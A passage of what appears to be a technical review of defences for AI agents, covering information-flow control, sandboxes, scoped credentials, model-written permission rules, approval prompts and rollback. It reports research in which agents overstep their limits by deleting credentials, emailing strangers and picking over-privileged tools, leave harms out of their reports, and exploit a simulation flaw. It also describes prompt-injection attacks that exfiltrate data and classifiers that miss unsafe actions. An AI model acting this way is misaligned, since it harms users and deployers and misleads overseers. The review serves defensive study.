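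The CaMeL paper points out that in the two-model design, which Willison proposed in 2023, an instruction planted in the email could still make the quarantined model return an address the attacker chose. CaMeL therefore runs the program in a special interpreter that tags each value with its source and who may read it. Anything computed from the email inherits the email's tags. Before each tool runs, a policy checks the tags on its inputs. The shop could let an address from an email change only the sender's own record, and require a person's approval for anything else.

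CaMeL defends against outsiders who plant instructions, but it does much less against a planning model with goals of its own. Such a model could write the deletion into the program itself, leaving only the tool policies to stop it. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, add that CaMeL also trusts the user's own request, which an attacker may have tricked the user into making. So CaMeL complements a rule like the shop's backup policy but cannot replace it.

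CaMeL also has no soundness theorem, and its tracking misses some leaks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) gives the example of a program that assumes a bank balance is high and corrects the assumption only if the balance is low. When the balance is high, the correction never runs, so CaMeL doesn't mark the assumption as secret, even though it now reveals the balance. A later step can then email it to an attacker. The paper also presents a programming language for agents, with a Lean proof that rules out such leaks. Whatever the secret data are, an outsider sees the same outcomes with the same probabilities, except that the secret data may affect whether the program finishes.

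Protecting each agent separately does not protect a team of them. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) set up three CaMeL agents, one of which coordinated the other two, and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. The coordinator included a summary of the data in its message to the agent that sends notifications. That agent's planner treated the whole message as a trusted request, so the agent emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. When the researchers made the agents send instructions and data through separate channels, no attack in their tests succeeded.

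### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

Most measurements of the loss in task completion use AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, three times each. With the tool policies switched off, it completed 67% of them using one model and 71% using another. With the policies on, it blocked every attack but completed only 37.5% with either model. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version of CaMeL let through none of 629 attacks and completed 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack.

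Separating planning from data lowers task completion even without policies, because the planner has to write the whole program before it receives any results. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured this on 112 industrial maintenance tasks with five models. CaMeL reduced the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The separate channels between agents reduced it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two.

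AgentDojo probably makes CaMeL look better than it is. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan in response to what it learns. They wrote 60 tasks that all require this, such as a purchase where the checkout page tells the agent to log in first, and report severe losses for CaMeL and other defences that depend on an initial plan. Fixing a shop's software is likely to resemble these tasks more than paying a bill does.

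Later designs have recovered some of the loss. Garby and his colleagues built an agent that tests its program on invented data, so it can correct mistakes before it sees anything untrusted. Its planner can also approve particular uses of untrusted data in advance. With its protections always on, the agent completed 75% of the banking tasks using GPT-5.2, and across three models it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Better models help too. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which describes a similar system called FIDES, reports that a stronger model raised completion of the travel tasks from 41% to 68%. The loss is shrinking, but it is still large for open-ended work.

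### Outside the reach of a proof

Both successful attacks on Garby's agent exploited the same task, in which the user asked the agent to read a file and make whatever payment it specified. The attacker had replaced the file with a fraudulent bill. To refuse, the agent would have had to recognise the fraud from the wording. A rule about where data came from cannot do that and can only forbid all payments based on files, including legitimate ones. An agent can also do harm purely through what it writes. If the shop's agent tells a customer that a recalled heater is safe, it has not made a forbidden tool call. Sankar and colleagues found that attacks of this kind still succeeded in 30.2% of customer-service and travel runs with their checker, compared with 41.0% without it.

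Permitted actions can do serious damage as well. Under the backup policy, the agent may overwrite every customer's name with a blank, because an edit removes no row. It could then back up the ruined table and delete all the rows, which the policy allows because the backup is only a few minutes old. If the backup service keeps only the latest copy, the shop cannot recover the names. A better policy would require a backup from before the agent's first edit, forbid the agent to replace older copies, and cap the number of edits. Somebody has to think of these rules, though each is as easy to prove as the original one.

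A proof can succeed because the policy is empty. In one of Moon and Varshney's trials, an agent was supposed to open only approved documents, but the policy template had a place to list tool calls and none to list documents. When the AI that wrote the specification could see the program's code, it left that list blank. Dafny then verified that every call on the list was approved, which was true because the list was empty. The specification also passed three automatic checks for poor specifications. A person who reads the finished policy and tries it against a few bad actions may catch this sort of mistake, so the deployer should not rely on the proof checker to find it.

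Policies that depend on human approval have a similar weakness. *Agenra* (2026), which describes another verified system for authorising agents' actions, states that its monitor checks whether an approval exists and is unused, but not whether the reviewer judged correctly. Willison worries that people who receive too many approval requests will start saying yes to everything.

The guarantee also depends on the layers beneath the containment layer. Moon and Varshney list the Dafny checker and compiler, and the code that turns the model's output into typed actions, among the things it relies on. Their model of the program leaves out timing, hardware faults and simultaneous actions. If another program erased the backup just after the layer had checked its age, the deletion would still go ahead. Operating system flaws can also last for years. They cite Copy Fail, a flaw disclosed in April 2026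 that had let programs gain extra privileges on Linux for nearly a decade. A narrow interface helps because an agent that can only read, edit, back up and delete has far fewer ways to exploit such a flaw than an agent with a shell.

Bloomfield and Rushby observe that many disasters came from unexpected interactions between components that each worked as specified, often because engineers had defined the system too narrowly. For example, the shop's layer might enforce the backup rule correctly, and the backup service might make an encrypted copy every night. But if the only key to those copies is in the database that the agent is allowed to delete, deleting the database makes the copies unreadable.

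## Experiments on restricting what agents can reach and do

Proofs about a short list of typed actions do not cover a shell, which a coding agent needs for much of its work. Deployers can put the shell in a sandbox and limit the credentials available there. Experiments can measure how much harm and how much useful work these restrictions prevent, though few have measured both at once.

### How a sandbox isolates an agent

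In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) built a strict sandbox for coding agents from standard features of the Linux operating system. Linux runs every program under a user account, which determines what the program may do. The researchers gave the agent an account without administrator rights. The agent can't escape its limits by starting another program, because the new program inherits them and the researchers set a flag that stops it from gaining more rights.

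The system's folders were read-only, and the agent could write only to a working folder and some temporary space. It could still read files everywhere, so this protected the system's files from tampering but not from disclosure. The online shop would therefore have to keep customer records out of the sandbox.

All network traffic went through a proxy, a program that relays requests. The proxy ran under a separate account and allowed connections only to a list of about 205 domains that software developers commonly use. A firewall blocked direct connections. Before each run, automatic probes tested every restriction, and the run went ahead only if all the restrictions worked.

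The operating system enforces these limits whatever command the model writes. An approval prompt is a weaker boundary. Anthropic warns in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, that without sandboxing, a shell command the user approves can write anywhere the user's account can.

### Credentials for a single task

A sandbox needs some openings so the agent can deliver its work, and the agent's credentials determine what it can do through those openings. If an engineer lends an agent a personal login, the agent can do everything the engineer can until somebody revokes it. A task-specific credential might permit only changes to the addresses in thirty customer records and expire after an hour.

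Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a way to let an agent use GitHub, a website where programmers store code, without giving it the real GitHub token. The sandbox holds a limited credential that the agent presents to a proxy outside. The proxy checks the credential and the request, for example to ensure that the agent is changing only the branch of the code assigned to it, and then attaches the real token. The agent can't leak the token because it never holds it. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends that a separate service issue a new short-lived credential for each operation.

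Expiry limits how long a stolen credential is useful, but it does little against a fast mistake. An agent that can delete a database in nine seconds will finish long before a one-hour credential expires. Narrow permissions matter more in that case, but many services offer only broad ones. In *PAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues give the example of OAuth, a standard way for users to let one application act on their account with another. OAuth grants permission to make transfers in general, when the task may only be to send $100 to Bob.

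According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a deployer can narrow an agent's permissions by restricting which tools it can see, the values it can enter into them, the amount of data they return, and the authority it can pass to other agents. Because system diagrams often omit some of the routes by which an agent can act, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends inspecting the running agent and listing every destructive action it could take without a new human decision, including actions through other services.

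### What agents do with permissions they do not need

Unneeded permissions would matter little if agents didn't use them. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario offered six tools that could do the task, three of which had broader permissions than it required. They made the narrower tools fail for temporary reasons, such as a connection error, and gave the agent up to five turns.

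Six of the models used a broad tool in more than 30% of scenarios while an untried narrow one was still available. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Tool failures made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 went straight to a broad tool in only 5 scenarios, but switched to one in 13 more after trying one narrow tool and in another 35 after trying two.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same scenarios on eight models and labelled each tool with its level of privilege. The labels reduced the use of broad tools by up to 19.3 percentage points. When the researchers also told the agents to use the least privilege necessary, the share of scenarios completed without a broad tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1% in the best configuration. This was a large improvement, but agents still fell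 short in almost half the scenarios, so an operator that doesn't want its agent to use a tool should remove the tool.

Agents with shell access overstep in more damaging ways. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four coding products on 500 harmless tasks, in about 7,500 runs, and recorded unauthorised actions. In one task, when a user asked them to tidy a folder containing two junk files and the only copy of some production credentials, three of the four products deleted the credentials.

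OpenHands, which asks before it continues, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model. The three more permissive products overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7%. The product made more difference than the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, overstepped in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands and 27.7% in Claude Code. But the products also differ in their tools and built-in instructions, so asking first may not explain the whole gap.

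Written limits on what an agent may do were less reliable than they first appeared. On 76 selected scenarios in Claude Code, a paragraph stating what the agent was allowed to touch reduced overstepping by the model GLM-4.6 from 17.1% to zero. In a more varied set of scenarios, clearer limits in the prompt lowered the rate of overstepping by only 2.6 percentage points.

### Harmful improvisation after ordinary errors

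In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) studied how agents with wide access respond to everyday errors. They define an accidental meltdown as unsafe behaviour in response to a harmless error, with no attacker involved. Their test environment simulated seven errors, four on the agent's own computer, such as a missing file, and three on the web, such as a page that no longer exists. They tested five agent products and nine models, most often GPT-5. They gave the coding agents full access to files and the shell because they believed many users do the same.

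Of the 2,000 runs with an error, 1,297 included at least one behaviour of medium or high severity. The agents left about half of these behaviours out of their final reports. In one run, an agent received a notice from a website that it had made too many requests for a data file. The agent searched more and more widely, found an email address in the site owner's résumé, and sent the owner an unsolicited message asking for the data.

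The comparison with error-free runs is the strongest part of the study. In 406 successful, error-free runs of the same tasks, the grading flagged only three behaviours, one of medium severity and none of high severity. Agents have less reason to improvise when a run succeeds, which somewhat exaggerates the contrast, but the gap is far too large for that to explain it.

The 65% figure comes only from runs that contained an error, so it does not show how often agents melt down in ordinary use. Just over half of the error runs with GPT-5 used the same error, a missing web page. The count also covers much more than damage, including scanning websites, making false claims in a report and trying to gain administrator rights.

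Restrictions would stop only some of these behaviours. Without an email tool, the agent couldn't have written to the site's owner. But no permission setting would have helped in another run, where an agent mistook a web page for the requested data and reported a successful analysis of it. Jha and colleagues did not test sandboxes or narrower permissions. They considered stopping agents after a set number of steps, because runs with meltdowns tended to be longer, but found in a preliminary analysis that this lost a lot of useful work.

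Restrictions also cause errors. When the sandbox blocks a command, the agent sees a message such as "permission denied", which is one of the errors that led to meltdowns. If the shop blocks one route to its customer records but leaves another open, the agent may look for the open one, so it is safer to restrict all the routes to something valuable together.

### Policies written by a model

A shop that gives its agent fifty different jobs a day will not write permissions for each one by hand. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that no developer sets an agent's permissions for each task. The agent has only a plain-language request from a user who may know nothing about security.

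In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) use a language model to turn the user's request into rules that specify which tools the agent may use and what values it may enter. If the request is to correct the address of customer 4182, the rules might allow a change to that customer's address and nothing else. Ordinary software then checks every tool call and blocks any that no rule allows.

Tasks often need more permissions than was obvious from the request, so the model proposes new rules as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the new rules with the old ones. Rules that only remove permissions take effect at once, but rules that add permissions need approval. If an attacker fools the model into proposing more access, somebody can therefore still refuse it.

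Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, the set of simulated tasks also used to test CaMeL, and on a similar set called ASB. GPT-4o ran the agent and wrote the rules. To imitate a careless user, the system approved every request for more access. Even so, only 1.0% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded, compared with 39.9% when the agent had no such rules. On ASB the share was 3.9%, down from 70.3%. The agents completed about as many tasks as they did without Progent. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion of access, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. Only 6% of rule updates needed approval.

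These results cover attacks in which outsiders plant instructions in what the agent reads. In the tests, the model wrote its first rules from an honest request, before the agent had read anything hostile. The results don't show whether such rules would prevent a meltdown, which Jha and colleagues consider an open question for this whole family of defences. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules.

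Models make mistakes when they write permission rules for agents. In *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026) asked models which files an agent would need to read, change or run in each of 120 tasks, and compared the answers with permissions that people had reviewed. Leading models often left out access that the task required and granted access to sensitive files that the task didn't require. Giving a model more time to reason only made it more consistent in the kind of mistake it already tended to make.

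Splitting the work into two steps gave better results. The model first walked through the task and listed everything it might need, then questioned each item. For models that had been too strict, this raised success on tasks involving sensitive files by up to 15.8%, and it made attacks less successful on every model tested.

*ActGov* (2026) also uses records of honest runs to find rules that are too strict, and records of successful attacks to find rules that are missing. Before a new policy takes effect, a solver must confirm that it meets certain fixed requirements. But a solver cannot judge whether a job about invoices needs the customer table. The shop should therefore write its most important prohibitions itself, such as a ban on deleting tables, and let the model decide only what to allow within them. Progent supports permanent rules like these, and rules for a single task cannot weaken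 them.

### What restrictions cost in completed work

Davidovich and colleagues measured how much their sandbox reduced agents' performance on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, a test of work done through a shell. They ran 12 models three times on each task with no restrictions, again without administrator rights, and again in the full sandbox. Seven tasks became impossible in the sandbox. On the other 82, the success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Removing administrator rights accounted for 5.6 of those 7.4 percentage points.

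For some models, the sandbox raised costs more than it reduced success. Across all 89 tasks, Grok 4.5's success rate fell by 7.1 percentage points and its running cost rose by 167.3%, while Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell by 18.3 points and its cost rose by 21.4%. Blocked agents seldom gave up early, and many ran out of time or finished with a wrong solution. The researchers read 200 sandboxed runs of two tasks and found that nearly all the extra cost came from agents building substitutes for things they could not obtain, such as assembling a tool from its source code.

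Most of the loss came from 32 tasks whose standard solution no longer worked in the sandbox. Success on these fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. On the 50 tasks whose standard solution still worked, success fell from 73.8% to 71.8%, which could be due to chance. The shop could therefore test a proposed sandbox with little effort by replaying some of last month's finished jobs inside it. The jobs that fail would show where the limits are likely to interfere with work.

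The agents in this experiment received no warning about the sandbox and discovered each limit by running into it. A deployer might reduce the loss by describing the limits in advance.

The table sets these results beside those for the rule checker that Sankar and colleagues built, the one with a proof in Lean.

| Restriction | Harm without and with it | Tasks completed without and with it |
|---|---|---|
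| Progent on AgentDojo (Shi and colleagues) | 39.9% and 1.0% of attacks succeeded | About the same |
| Rule checker for tool calls (Sankar and colleagues) | At least 33 forbidden calls, and none | 72.7% and 70.9% |
| Asking before continuing: Claude Code and OpenHands (Qu and colleagues) | 27.7% and 1.1% of runs overstepped, with Sonnet 4.6 | 69.9% and 74.8%, across models |
| Full sandbox, 82 solvable tasks (Davidovich and colleagues) | Not measured | 72.5% and 65.1% |

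Limits on tool calls hindered agents little in these tests, probably because the tasks used a small set of well-defined tools. The sandbox hindered them more because coding work can draw on almost any part of a computer. OpenHands appears to have improved on both measures, but Qu and colleagues excluded its timed-out runs, which may have inflated its completion rate.

Whether the sandbox is worth its cost depends on how much work the agent does. If the shop's agent handles 10,000 jobs a year and each extra failure costs $100 of an engineer's time, a loss of 7.4 points costs $74,000 a year. With the earlier estimate of a 2% annual chance of a $10 million failure, a sandbox that removes nine tenths of the harm saves $180,000 and passes Hand's test. If the chance is only 0.5%, it saves $45,000 and fails.

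### Approval prompts and fatigue

 

Until Anthropic changed the default on several plans in 2026, Claude Code normally asked the user before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a drawback called approval fatigue, in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Anthropic found that users approved roughly 93% of the prompts. Most of those commands may have been harmless, so the high rate does not prove that users were careless. The share of harmful commands that users refuse would be a better measure of how carefully they review.

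Sandboxing reduces how often an agent has to ask for permission, because the user sets boundaries in advance and the agent can run commands inside them without asking. Anthropic reported 84% fewer permission prompts in internal use after adding sandboxing to Claude Code.

The 84% figure measures interruptions, not harm. More commands now run without anyone reading them, so fewer prompts make people safer only if the sandbox contains nothing valuable. In that case, a mistake inside the sandbox does little damage, and the user has more attention for the remaining prompts.

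Sandboxes take effort to maintain because somebody has to configure each new capability. Permission prompts interrupt the user, and some users prefer to turn them off. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses the prompts. Auto mode is a compromise in which a classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe, makes most of the approval decisions for the user. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier missed 17% of 52 overeager actions. With so few cases, the true miss rate for such actions could be from about 9% to 30%. That may be acceptable inside a sandbox, but the classifier is a poor sole defence for a machine that holds the password to a live database.

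### Measuring severity apart from success

Most of these experiments count failures, whereas damage limitation is meant to make each failure less harmful. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure how often failures occur separately from how harmful they are. They tested 15 models on general research tasks and simulated airline customer service. A language model checked the records of each run for rule violations, such as a wrong refund or a skipped identity check, and rated the severity of each as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1). A task with several violations receives the rating of the worst one.

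Rabanser and colleagues calculate their safety score by multiplying the probability of a violation by its average severity, the same product as *p* × *h*, and subtracting the result from 1. An agent that commits low-severity violations in 20% of tasks scores 0.95, and so does one that commits high-severity violations in 5%. The separate harm score is 0.75 for the first agent and 0 for the second. They also keep safety out of their overall reliability average, because an average could hide catastrophic behavior in an agent that behaves well 99% of the time.

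The newest leading models broke fewer rules, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common. The severity scale is too compressed to estimate financial losses. It counts a high-severity violation as only four times as bad as a low-severity one, but leaking the whole customer list could easily do thousands of times as much harm as one mistaken refund.

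Scores from a language model also need checking. Jha and colleagues used GPT-5.4 mini to grade their runs, and it agreed with human experts on 89.2% of severity ratings after the researchers rewrote the guidance in response to earlier disagreements. When they gave 150 runs with meltdowns to a model from another company, the two models agreed on whether a meltdown had occurred in 82% of them. This level of agreement is enough to detect a large difference between conditions, but not a small one. For a damaged database, researchers could count the records lost instead of relying on a model's scores.

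The results depend heavily on the choice of scenarios. *SNARE (2026)*, which generates tasks designed to provoke overeager behaviour, found it in about a fifth of 10,000 runs. Deployers can't treat that rate as a forecast, because ordinary work contains fewer tasks like these. The simulations also leave out features of real deployments, such as forgotten credentials and customers who act on a false message before anyone corrects it.

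Such tests are too small to measure rare disasters. Five runs of the 26 airline tasks give 130 runs for each model. If none of them contained a severe violation, the true rate could still be around 2% of tasks. The shop's assumed failure rate of 2% a year, spread over 10,000 jobs, is one failure in 500,000 jobs. A benchmark of this size could not detect that rate or show that a restriction had halved it.

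The effect of a restriction on severity is much easier to measure, because researchers can stage the failure. They could order an agent to delete the customer table a hundred times with a cap in place and a hundred times without one, then count the missing records each time. Rabanser and colleagues compared models and did not vary permissions, but such an experiment would need to separate severity from frequency as they did.

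## Experiments on undoing what an agent has done

A cap limits how many records an agent can destroy, and rollback determines how many of those the shop gets back (*R* in the severity formula). Researchers test rollback by staging a failure, such as a booking that cannot go through, and checking what remains after the repair.

### Snapshots, logs and transactions

A snapshot is a copy of a system's state at one moment, such as the shop's nightly backup. Most databases also write every change to a log in the order it happens. If an agent starts corrupting the customer table at 3 p.m., an engineer can load the midnight snapshot and replay the log up to just before the corruption began.

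If nobody noticed the problem until 5 p.m., the last two hours of the log mix the agent's changes with customers' orders, and somebody has to separate them. This is much easier if the agent has its own credential and the log records which credential was used for each change.

Transactions can avoid some of this work. A transaction is a group of database changes that take effect together or not at all. A program opens the transaction, makes its changes, and then either commits them, which makes them permanent, or rolls them back. Other users normally see nothing until the commit. But the database may lock the affected records in the meantime, so others have to wait to change them. A wait of a few milliseconds hardly matters, but an agent may spend an hour on one task, and the records could stay locked for that long.

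*SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) addressed the same problem in ordinary databases, where long transactions held up short ones. It proposed splitting a long job into a sequence of short transactions, called a saga, and giving each one a compensating transaction. The database guarantees that either the whole sequence finishes or compensating transactions amend the part that ran. If the third step fails, the system compensates for the second and then for the first. Other users don't have to wait for the whole job to finish, but they can see and use the results of the first two steps before the system offsets them.

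### Four actions and their remedies

Suppose a customer asks to upgrade an order from a $60 lamp to an $85 one, and the shop's agent confuses them with another customer who has the same surname. It edits the other customer's order, charges their card another $25, emails a confirmation and deletes the old invoice. The shop discovers the mistake the next morning.

| Action | Needed beforehand | Remedy | What may remain |
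|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the order | The old values | Restore them | The warehouse has already sent the dearer lamp |
| Charge the card | The payment reference | Offset it with a refund | An overdraft fee |
| Email the customer | Nothing would help | Neither restore nor offset; send a correction | The customer has acted on the first email |
| Delete the invoice | A copy out of the agent's reach | Restore it | Nothing, if the copy is complete |

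Sagas usually compensate in reverse order because later steps tend to depend on earlier ones. Here, the agent saved the payment reference in the order record, so restoring that record first would erase the reference the shop needs for the refund. The shop should therefore restore the invoice, refund the charge and then restore the order. It should depart from reverse order by sending the customer the correction last, so that the message can confirm the refund.

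Repairs can fail too. If three repairs each work 95% of the time, independently, all three work only about 86% of the time. Someone also has to prepare them. In *The Rollback Is the Product*, a guide for software teams, paddo (2026) points out that a correcting transaction is code you have to write before you need it.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) classifies an agent's actions by whether they can be reversed and whether they can be postponed. The paper's software, also called Atomix, carries out reversible actions at once and reverses them if the task fails, which sometimes costs money, such as the fee for cancelling a hotel room. It postpones local changes, such as writing a file, and discards them if the task fails. It holds irreversible actions, such as emails and bank transfers, until the rest of the task has succeeded.

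Whether an action is reversible depends partly on how engineers build the tool. For example, a deleted invoice can be restored if the tool moves the file to a folder that the agent cannot empty, but not if the tool erases it.

### GoEX and undo commands written by a model

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is an early proposal to combine undo with limits on damage. It argues that people often find it easier to judge the result of an agent's action than to check the code before it runs. The agent could therefore act first, if the user can either undo the action or tolerate the worst it could do. A user might accept the risk that an agent sends a pizza to the wrong address, but not give it access to their bank account.

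GoEX offers two kinds of undo. In *reversal*, a language model writes a command that undoes the original. This lets other people keep using a database, but the model may get the command wrong. In *versioning*, GoEX keeps a database transaction open until the user decides whether to keep the changes, or uses Git to save earlier versions of files. Versioning is more reliable than reversal but slower.

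To test a reversal, GoEX has the model invent a small version of the database, then runs the action and its reversal there. This version may lack features that cause trouble in the real database, such as a rule that deletes a customer's orders along with the customer's record. For actions that can't be undone, GoEX restricts access, for example by letting an agent read email but not send it. Its first method for choosing which credentials to release was a crude search of the user's request for the name of a service. Patil and colleagues reported no recovery rates, so GoEX is useful as a design but provides little evidence of how often reversals work.

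### Undo and retry in cloud repair

In *STRATUS*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured how much undo helps when agents repair faulty cloud services. Their system, also called STRATUS, records the service's state before each repair attempt, then runs at most 20 commands. It scores the severity of the fault from alerts, broken service guarantees and unhealthy machines. If the attempt makes the score worse or crashes the service, the system undoes the commands, starting with the last. It rejects any command it cannot undo, or replaces it with one it can.

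The researchers tested STRATUS on 13 simulated faults, using GPT-4o. It fixed nine when it could undo and retry, but only two when it had a single attempt. When it could retry but not undo, each attempt began in whatever state the last had left, and it fixed three. Undo also cut the average time per problem with retries from 1,222 seconds to 812. Thirteen problems are too few to establish the size of the benefit, but the comparison is good evidence that failed repairs make later ones harder.

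On a second set of 18 problems, STRATUS fixed nine, but in eight problems it exploited a flaw in the simulation that made the fault disappear when a program was restarted. A real hardware defect or bad setting would remain after a restart.

Chen and colleagues also proved that the severity score between attempts never rises above its starting value. The proof assumes that undo restores the earlier state exactly and that only one agent makes changes at a time. The result does not limit the harm *during* an attempt. In one of their examples, severity rises from 15 to 30 before undo brings it back to 15. A customer who tried to pay in the meantime would still have had worse service.

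### Branches, outboxes and logs

Later systems build undo into the agent's environment. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes BranchFS, a file system that gives an agent what appears to be its own copy of a folder. BranchFS uses copy-on-write, which means it copies a file only when the agent first changes it and reads every other file from the original folder. If the agent deletes a file, BranchFS adds a marker that hides it. BranchFS can copy the agent's changes back to the original folder to keep them, or discard them to undo the agent's work.

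Creating a branch took about 0.3 milliseconds, whether the folder held 100 files or 10,000. Discarding a megabyte of changes took 0.9 milliseconds. These tests measured only speed. Wang and Zheng point out that discarding a branch does not undo anything the agent sent over the network.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adds an outbox for such actions. The system makes file changes in a shadow copy and holds outgoing messages, much as Tether does with shell commands. But it checks the whole task at the end, including where confidential data went and how many files the agent wants to delete. It then either releases all the changes and messages or discards them all.

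The researchers tested rollback in 15 trials of five scripted failures, checking each time whether the work could continue afterwards. The work could continue in all 15 trials with Cordon, but in none with an ordinary Git restore. The Git restore left a median of 73 differences in the files because Git had not been tracking everything the agent created. A more thorough Git clean-up succeeded in 12 trials but failed where the agent had changed a file's permissions, which Git mostly ignores. Teams that rely on Git for rollback should therefore check which changes it doesn't track.

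Cordon also blocked all 45 tasks in a set of risky ones, while methods based on existing defences blocked 14. The researchers built those tasks around risks that become visible only when several steps are examined together. Cordon examines steps this way, so its perfect score does not predict how well it would do in ordinary use.

A flight booking is stored on the airline's computer, so the agent has no shadow copy to restore. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that handles such cases by logging every tool call. When a call fails, the system retries it, then looks for an alternative, and finally compensates for the earlier calls, starting with those that depend on others. Toolmakers can list the opposite of each tool, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight". If they don't, a language model has to guess it.

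In the hardest test, an agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so it had to cancel the first two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC cancelled both in two of three runs. SagaLLM, an earlier system that plans the whole job in advance, did so in one. An ordinary agent never did, even when told to recover from failures. With the stronger GPT-5.4, all three failed in every run. Three runs are too few to rank the systems, but the failures show that they can't yet be relied on to cancel two bookings.

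A system can also compensate far too many times. In another test, Perera and colleagues removed the spending limits from SagaLLM, whose published code they had needed to modify, and it made about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it stopped. If the bookings had been real, each compensation would have been another action on somebody's account. A deployer should cap compensating actions as well as the original ones.

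RAC has a riskier default. If it finds no compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. That is correct for a database search but not for sending an email. A safer rule would treat an unknown tool as irreversible until a developer has classified it.

The costs of these systems are hard to compare because each team measured something different.

| System | Measured on | Cost |
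|---|---|---|
| STRATUS | 13 cloud faults | $0.88 per problem, against $0.16 for a single attempt |
| BranchFS | Reading a large file | 19% of normal speed, or 82% with a shortcut for unchanged files |
| Cordon | 45 risky tasks, with a user approving each | 31.4 seconds per task, against 25.6 |
| RAC | Simulated telecom support | 58 seconds per task, against 16 |
| Atomix | Each tool call | Microseconds |

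RAC took longer partly because it completed 99% of the telecom tasks, most of which the ordinary agent declined. For most office work, these delays are small compared with the time the model itself takes.

### Delaying an action or repairing it

Mohammadi and colleagues directly compared delaying an action with repairing its effects afterwards. They set up a task that ended in an email and made it go wrong in five ways, including a tool failure, a timeout and a late veto, 100 times each. The email should not have gone out in any of these 500 runs. It went out in all 500 without protection, in 400 with saga-style compensation, and in 200 when the system restored an earlier checkpoint and tried again. Atomix held the email back and sent none. It also delivered all 500 emails in a matching set of tasks that should have succeeded.

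Two older methods of holding actions back also let nothing through once engineers had adapted them to email, so the result is due more to the delay than to Atomix itself. Atomix also needs correct labels. When the researchers deliberately mislabeled the email as reversible, Atomix sent 300 of the 500.

When the system could reverse most of the actions, repairing them afterward worked about as well as delaying them. In simulated retail support with faults in 30% of tool calls, a deliberately harsh rate, Atomix finished 17 of 30 tasks cleanly and checkpoint restoration finished 16. The other methods finished at most two. It therefore makes sense to delay only the actions that the system can't reverse.

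Some actions cannot wait, because the next step depends on their result. The shop has to know that a card payment has gone through before it ships the lamp. When the system holds two irreversible actions and then releases them, one can also fail after the other has gone through. It may send the email and then find that the bank transfer fails, and no software on the shop's side can guarantee that either both happen or neither does.

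Delay also works only if something triggers a cancellation in time. In the email test, a technical event always did. An agent that deliberately sends the customer list to an outsider may complete every step without an error, and the system would then release the email on schedule. Atomix allows an extra check before release, but Mohammadi and colleagues leave the deployer to decide what it checks. A delay therefore offers little protection against an alignment failure unless a monitor or a person can recognise the harm.

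Suppose the shop's agent sends 10,000 emails a year, and holding each one for an hour costs five cents in inconvenience, or $500 in total. Suppose also that ten of the emails are harmful, and each would do $200 of harm that a correction couldn't repair. If staff catch half of them within the hour, the delay prevents $1,000 of harm and passes Hand's test. If customers expected an immediate reply and each delay cost 15 cents, the total would be $1,500 and the delay would fail the test.

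### When restoring the data is not enough

A data leak usually can't be undone, but a leaked password is a partial exception. The shop can change the password so that the published one no longer works, but this doesn't undo anything someone did with it before the change.

A message is also difficult to take back once someone has read it. A customer who is mistakenly told that an order is cancelled may buy the same thing elsewhere within minutes, so a correction the next day would come too late. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly extends the point to agents that only gather information, since people and other software may act on their wrong answers.

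Restoring data can create new errors when people have already acted on the agent's change. Suppose the agent sets the price of a $500 sofa to $50, and 40 customers order one before anyone notices. Correcting the price leaves the 40 orders in place. The shop can honour them, at a cost of $18,000, or cancel them and disappoint the customers. If it restores the whole database to its state an hour earlier, the orders disappear but the customers have still been charged. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adds that when several agents work at once, compensating for one agent's actions may require coordinating with the others.

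An agent may also repeat the harmful action after restoration. *ACRFence* (2026) describes an agent that makes a payment and then crashes, after which the system restores its memory to a point before the payment. The agent has no record of having paid, so it pays again. Because it generates a new reference number, the payment service treats the second request as a separate payment. This kind of duplication occurred in all 10 runs with restoration and in none of 10 without it.

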